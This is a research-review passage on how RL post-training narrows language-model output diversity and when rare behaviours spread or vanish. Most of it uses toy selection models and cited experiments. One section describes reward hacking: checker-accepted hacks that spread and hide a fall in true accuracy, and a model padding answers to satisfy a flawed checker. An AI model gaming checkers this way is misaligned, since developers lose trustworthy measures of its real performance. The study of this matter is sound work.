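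The comparison of correct solutions alone covers two of the three runs. About 51% of the three-word sequences in the fine-tuned model's correct solutions were distinct, compared with 44% for GRPO, and cutting the solutions to the same length barely changed the gap. GRPO's correct solutions were therefore less varied in wording. But this compares two trained models, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning made correct solutions more varied than they were before.

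Greater variety also didn't help on difficult problems. On the hardest MATH problems, the untrained model scored highest at every k from 1 to 16. The fine-tuned model scored 3 to 3.5 points lower at one, two and four attempts. The GRPO model's deficit grew from 0.7 points at one attempt to 3.7 at 16, but it was never statistically significant. Comparing only the two trained models would have made GRPO appear to improve performance on these problems, when its scores had only fallen less than the fine-tuned model's.

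Keeping the shortest correct answer may have contributed to the fine-tuned model's losses, since difficult problems often need longer solutions. GRPO also learned from failed answers, and Rath and colleagues don't claim to know which difference between the methods mattered. Larger models may behave differently. Rath and colleagues cite Kim and colleagues (2026), who found that GRPO raised token entropy in two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, while self-distillation lowered it.

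### Narrowing at different stages of training

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed three lines of Olmo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, using checkpoints its developers released from every stage of training. The Think line was first fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models. The Instruct line started from the fine-tuned Think model, which was then trained on data from a wider range of sources. Both lines then went through DPO and reinforcement learning. In the third line, RL-Zero, reinforcement learning was applied directly to the base model.

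The researchers sampled 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, in percentage points of the base model's diversity.

| Line | Fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | None | None | −7 | 93% |

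Fine-tuning caused the largest losses of diversity, but this is weak evidence about self-training because both lines that used it trained on other models' answers. Reinforcement learning slightly raised diversity in the Think line and lowered it in the other two. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the Think model had little diversity left to lose by then. As in Gurung and colleagues' experiments, the same kind of training had different effects on models with different training histories.

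The RL-Zero variants may have kept their high diversity partly because reinforcement learning changed them so little. They solved 50% to 61% of GSM8K problems on the first attempt, close to the base model's 56% and far below the Think model's 93%.

In story writing, the final Think model used more varied wording than the base model but told more similar stories. The score for distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the score for differences in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. *No Model Required* (2026) describes a different pattern in a 2024 study by Guo and colleagues, who repeatedly fine-tuned models on text-generation tasks. Variety in sentence structure fell faster than variety in vocabulary or meaning, and the declines were largest on creative tasks.

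Some loss of variety is the removal of mistakes. To separate this from narrowing among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity on six tasks with checkable answers, once for all answers and once for only the correct ones. When they counted only correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following precise instructions, 57% to 64% on math, 38% on one coding benchmark and less than 10% on another. On that last benchmark, a fall in overall variety would be almost no evidence that the model had lost correct solutions.

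Even when pass@k stays high, narrowing among correct answers can make extra samples less useful. Every model in the study solved 94% to 97% of GSM8K problems at least once in 16 attempts. Choosing the most common of the 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time. Two models both had about 49% accuracy on algebra problems, but choosing the most common answer added 15 points for the one with more varied correct answers and 7 points for the other.

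## Whether narrowing stops a rare behavior or results from its spread

Narrowing can either result from a rare behavior's spread or stop it. The behavior may have taken over and displaced the others. Alternatively, another behavior may be spreading faster and displacing it, or chance and the training algorithm may be favoring behaviors that were already common, which can remove the rare one before it spreads.

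### When the spread itself narrows the model

Suppose a base model faces ten types of problem and solves each type 20% of the time, so its pass@32 is about 99.9%. One answer in a thousand uses a method that always solves seven of the types and never solves the other three. If every answer comes to use this method, pass@1 rises to 70% and pass@32 falls to 70%, because extra attempts repeat the same method.

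This loss of coverage occurs only if training transfers between prompts, so that success on the seven types makes the method more common on the other three. The method passes five times as often as ordinary answers on the seven types but never passes on the three. If the model treated each type separately, filtering would spread the method on the seven types and remove it from the three. Pass@1 would then rise to 76%, and pass@32 would stay above 99.9%.

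The table shows the extreme case, in which the model uses the method equally often on every type. The method passes 70% of the time overall and ordinary answers pass 20%, so w is 3.5. Each round uses new problems, and retraining copies the pooled kept set exactly.

| Round | Method's share | Pass@1 | Pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 20% | 99.9% |
| 5 | 34% | 37% | 99.7% |
| 6 | 65% | 52% | 97% |
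| 7 | 87% | 63% | 87% |
| 8 | 96% | 68% | 77% |
| 10 | 99.6% | 70% | 71% |

Pass@32 hardly changes until the method has a majority. A steady pass@k is therefore no evidence that nothing is spreading.

Limiting the number of answers kept per prompt can prevent the takeover. With 64 attempts and one kept answer per problem, the method still grows about 3.5-fold per round at first, but it levels off at about 63% of answers. The three problem types it can't solve keep supplying almost as many training examples as the others, and all of those examples use ordinary methods. Pass@32 stays at about 97%.

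In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) produced a similar loss in a one-billion-parameter language model. They fine-tuned it to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters, Alice or Bob. Alice answered questions labeled A and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. The model initially chose each name about half the time. After reinforcement learning on A questions only, it almost always chose Alice. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions and fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the two sets were identical apart from the label.

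More attempts can't help a model that always refuses, so the loss affects pass@k as well. But training included no B questions, so nothing discouraged Alice's refusals on them. In the ten-type example, training includes three types on which the method fails, and those failures discourage its use. The experiment shows that transfer can destroy coverage, but not that transfer would overcome this opposing pressure. Both characters were also common from the start, unlike the rare behavior considered here.

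A reward hack can hide the loss. Suppose ordinary answers solve a problem 5% of the time, and the checker always accepts a hack that starts at 0.1% of answers. Pass@32 is about 81% at first, whether the checker or a perfect judge scores the answers. Once hacks make up 99% of answers, pass@32 is 100% by the checker's scores, but its true value is 1.6%.

Experiments with single attempts show the same kind of gap. In Li and colleagues' multiplication experiment, the checker's pass rate ended at 97.3% or higher whether they had removed the widely accepted error or the scattered ones, even where true accuracy differed by 38 points. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model against flawed checkers while an exact checker scored every answer. The model learned to pad its answers to satisfy one of the flawed checkers, and this lowered its true reward in every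 replication.

A flawed checker doesn't always lower accuracy, though. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, includes a study in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward but didn't affect accuracy on held-out problems. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, accuracy fell throughout training when hacks started at a level of 0.5, but rose along with the checker's pass rate when hacks started at 0.1. A rare hack could therefore go unnoticed at first even if developers measured true accuracy.

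### When a faster rival narrows the model

A rare behavior may also compete with a rival that is already common. Suppose 80% of answers are ordinary, 19.9% use a rival method that passes 1.5 times as often as ordinary answers, and 0.1% show the rare behavior. The table shows two versions of this competition under ideal filtering. Measured against ordinary answers, the rare behavior has w = 2 in one version and w = 1.3 in the other, which is shown in the last column.

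| Round | Ordinary answers | Rival | Rare behavior, w = 2 | Chance that two answers are of different kinds | Rare behavior, w = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19.9% | 0.1% | 32% | 0.10% |
| 5 | 34% | 64% | 1.4% | 47% | 0.16% |
| 10 | 6% | 86% | 7.7% | 25% | 0.11% |
| 15 | 0.7% | 72% | 27% | 41% | 0.06% |
| 19 | 0.1% | 46% | 54% | 50% | 0.03% |
| 30 | Under 0.1% | 3% | 97% | 7% | Under 0.01% |

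With w = 2, the rival delays the rare behavior from reaching a majority until round 19, instead of round 10. With w = 1.3, the rare behavior would reach a majority in round 27 without the rival. With the rival, it peaks near 0.16% in round 5 and then declines, because by then the rival has raised the average pass rate above that of the rare behavior.

In the w = 2 version, diversity rises as the rival catches up with ordinary answers, falls as the rival takes over, and rises again when the rare behavior becomes common. In round 10, the answers are less varied than at the start, but the rare behavior is 77 times as common. Researchers who tested only that checkpoint might wrongly conclude that narrowing had stopped the rare behavior.

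If ordinary answers pass 40% of the time, pass@1 starts at 44% and approaches 80% when the w = 2 behavior takes over, or 60% when the rival does. Pass@32 stays near 100% in both cases if each kind of answer has the same pass rate on every prompt. It falls only if the behavior that takes over fails on some prompts and spreads to them anyway.

In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection describes using a related equation to forecast such changes under GRPO. If p is a behavior's share, its log-odds L change at the rate

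dL/dt ≈ 2κη · g · p(1−p).

g is how far the behavior's rewards lie above those of the alternatives, measured in standard deviations within a group of answers, and κη is a constant for the training method. Reflection measured p and g before training, using a few dozen groups, and estimated κη from one completed run. The equation correctly predicted whether misbehaviors would spread or shrink under different reward functions. A version that predicts reward gains correlated at 0.79 with the actual gains across 318 runs, compared with 0.46 for a prediction based on pass@k alone.

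This is good evidence that reward differences influence which behaviors spread, but the forecast has two weaknesses for rare behaviors. A few dozen groups may contain no example of a one-in-a-thousand behavior. Also, g depends on the alternatives, so a value measured before training can become wrong when a competing behavior spreads. Such a forecast would predict continued growth for the behavior with w = 1.3, because that behavior starts out better than most answers.

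### When common behaviors become entrenched

Geodesic's toy model shows how narrowing can occur without any difference in pass rates. The model chooses among three actions, each with an adjustable parameter that determines its probability. Under exact policy-gradient training, the parameter of action i changes at the rate

p_i(r_i − V),

where p_i is the action's probability, r_i is its reward and V is the average reward. The factor p_i is why policy gradients favor the more common of two equally rewarded actions.

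This can reduce the share of a behavior that always works. Suppose a common method makes up 20% of answers, a rare one makes up 0.1%, and both always pass, while all other answers fail. Solving Geodesic's equation for this case shows that the rare method's share is about 0.025% by the time 99% of answers pass. Ideal filtering would have raised it to 0.5% by removing the failures.

Chance can have the same effect. Geodesic simulated training on finite samples, starting each run with two equally good actions at equal shares, and different runs ended up favoring different actions. Whichever action appeared more often in the first few batches gained a lead, and later updates enlarged it. Small batches and a high learning rate made the final results vary more.

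Researchers disagree about what causes the narrowing. In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) attribute it to the goal of maximizing average reward. To correct this, they divide each answer's reward by how often that answer appears in its group. On a grid with four equally good targets, GRPO ended up at one of them, while the corrected version reached all four. d'Aliberti and colleagues argue that the narrowing comes from how training pursues the goal, not from the goal itself. Their account fits the selection model better, because any mixture of equally rewarded answers has the same average reward, and ideal filtering raises the average without changing the ratio between those answers. Expert iteration should therefore entrench common behaviors less than policy gradients do, as long as retraining closely reproduces the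 kept set.

The usual reply to concerns about entrenchment is that a large enough advantage overcomes a head start. In Geodesic's example, a hack always works and honest attempts succeed 80% of the time. If 90% of attempts are honest, 1% are hacks and 9% fail outright, the average reward is 73%, and honest attempts get an update 23 times as large as hacks do. As training removes the outright failures, the average rises. Once these failures are less than a quarter as common as hacks, the average exceeds 80%. Honest attempts are then below average, so training makes them rarer and the hack takes over.

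Barzdukas and colleagues prove that in this kind of model, options with less than the highest reward eventually disappear, however common they were initially. But this can take a very long time. Once nearly all other attempts are honest, a hack with a 1% share needs about 270 units of training time to reach a majority, and one with a 0.1% share needs about 2,530. Before then, training may well end or the hack may drop out of the samples. Geodesic cautions that its toy models don't prove that language models behave this way.

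### A rare action that disappears or takes over

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) tracked a rare but useful action through training. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million text games, in which a player might have to open a locked chest. The usual tool, a key, works 80% of the time on a normal chest. It never works on a changed chest, so the player needs a different tool, such as a hammer. The researchers controlled how rarely the model switched tools before reinforcement learning by varying how often players switched in the training games.

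If a chest has a 5% chance of being changed, two failures with the key raise that chance to 57%. With only one attempt left, switching succeeds 57% of the time, about 1.6 times as often as using the key again (35%). With ideal filtering, switching would grow from one in 232 of these decisions to a majority in 11 rounds.

Under GRPO, switching didn't spread from that level. In 90 runs where it appeared in at most one in 232 decisions, no model learned to switch, and training cut the initial probability of switching by a quarter to a half. Most successes came from using the key, so training reinforced its use and made switching, the better action, rarer, as the account of entrenchment predicts.

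More training often reversed this result. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs that started at the one-in-232 level learned to switch. The best predictor of whether switching would spread was the expected number of groups with at least one successful switch, calculated before training. Switching had even odds of spreading when this number was about 35, a one-in-ten chance when it was 10, and a nine-in-ten chance when it was 80.

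An initial decline didn't rule out later spread either. When the researchers continued training models that had failed to learn switching, 21 of 30 learned it, compared with 9 of 10 runs from the original model. The difference could be due to chance. Splitting a fixed training budget into separate runs from the original model worked worse than spending it all on one run. Switching spread at least once in 9 of 10 trials with one run, 7 with two, 5 with four and 3 with eight. These restarts discarded all earlier progress, whereas a restarted round of expert iteration still trains on answers from the previous model.

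Transfer between prompts helped the rare action here. The models usually learned to switch for all nine tested rules or for none. In one run, the model never tried switching for a particular rule during training, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. The same transfer that eliminates ordinary methods in the ten-type example can spread a useful behavior to prompts where it hardly ever appears.

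These results support both the concern about entrenchment and the reply to it. Which one applies depends on how many successes the model sees before training ends. But the models had at most 85 million parameters and played games with a very limited vocabulary, so the threshold of 35 groups is unlikely to apply directly to larger models. The researchers also didn't test expert iteration, where fine-tuning on even a few successful switches might have a larger effect.

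### Telling the explanations apart

The table compares what each explanation predicts in the examples above.

| Cause of narrowing | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Rare behavior's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The behavior spreads to prompts where it fails | Rises from 20% to 70% | Falls from 99.9% to 70%, mostly after the behavior has a majority | Rises from 0.1% to nearly 100% |
| A rival spreads, but the behavior has w = 2 | Rises from 44% toward 80% | Stays near 100% if all methods work on all prompts | Rises, with a majority in round 19 |
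| A rival spreads, and the behavior has w = 1.3 | Rises from 44% toward 60% | Stays near 100% if all methods work on all prompts | Peaks near 0.16% in round 5, then falls |
| A common, equally good method becomes entrenched | Rises from 20% to 99% | Stays near 100% on that prompt | Falls from 0.1% to 0.025% |

Pass@1 rises in every row, so it can't distinguish between the explanations. Pass@k can also fall under entrenchment, if training favors the problems a model already solves. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how ordinary reinforcement learning does this when a model's few successes come from a small number of problems, collapsing toward those problems. Researchers therefore need to measure the behavior's share over time to tell the explanations apart.

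The best evidence for entrenchment comes from tasks where several correct answers earn the same reward. D'Aliberti and colleagues used problems such as graph coloring, where a program can identify each distinct solution. After reinforcement learning, a three-billion-parameter model's correct answers were less varied in 14 of 15 comparisons. On one set of 128 Python problems, the model solved 73 in more than one way before training and as few as 22 afterward. The lost solutions would have passed just as often on the same prompts, so a lower pass rate there can't explain why they disappeared. But the surviving solutions might share a style that did better on other prompts, and training on those prompts could have made that style more common here too.

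Their replay results make entrenchment the more likely explanation. Training equally on one stored example of each solution increased both variety and accuracy. Some of the accuracy gain could come from the extra training, so they also compared this method with replaying solutions in proportion to how often the model had found them. On graph problems, equal replay produced about 0.6 more distinct solutions per problem and raised pass@8 by 6.6 points. Across all five kinds of task, it made no overall difference to accuracy, so the model could keep its rare solutions without becoming less accurate.

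Another test is to change the training algorithm but keep the same checker. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared GRPO with evolution strategies, which score many randomly altered copies of a model and move its parameters toward the better ones. The two methods used about the same amount of computation. After training on grade-school math, models trained with GRPO scored below the original model on both pass@16 and pass@32 in 15 of 18 comparisons. Evolution strategies raised average pass@1, pass@16 and pass@32.

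GRPO and evolution strategies both reward correct answers, so if narrowing came only from the spread of methods that pass more often, both should have caused it. Only GRPO did, which suggests that GRPO itself contributes. But GRPO also raised pass@1 more on average, so evolution strategies may have preserved coverage partly by changing the model's choice of methods less.

Repeated runs from the same starting model can also help show whether a behavior spread because of its advantage or by chance. With large samples, a behavior with an advantage should take over in most runs. If chance is responsible, the behavior that takes over should vary between runs, as it does in Geodesic's simulations. Close to the threshold, a single run is weak evidence, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues saw switching take over in some runs and disappear in others under the same settings.

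A late fall in true pass@1 needs a different explanation when the checker is accurate. In *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained two families of models with five versions of reinforcement learning, and accuracy rose, then dropped abruptly. They argue that training concentrates each prompt's answers on a single strategy until the model has too few strategies left to stay accurate. In the selection model, however, concentrating on one method never lowers the average pass rate on the training problems, so narrowing alone can't produce the drop. Balancing several strategies during training prevented the collapse and raised scores by up to 13.4 points, but this remedy also gave the model lists of approaches written by another language model, which may account for part of the gain.

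A rare strategy's share is hard to track mainly because the strategy is hard to recognize in ordinary text. *Rewarding the Rare* (2026) has a language model group answers by their overall solution strategy, then gives rare correct strategies larger updates. Researchers could use the same grouping to count strategies after each round, without changing the updates, and see whether a rare one starts to grow before or after the others disappear.
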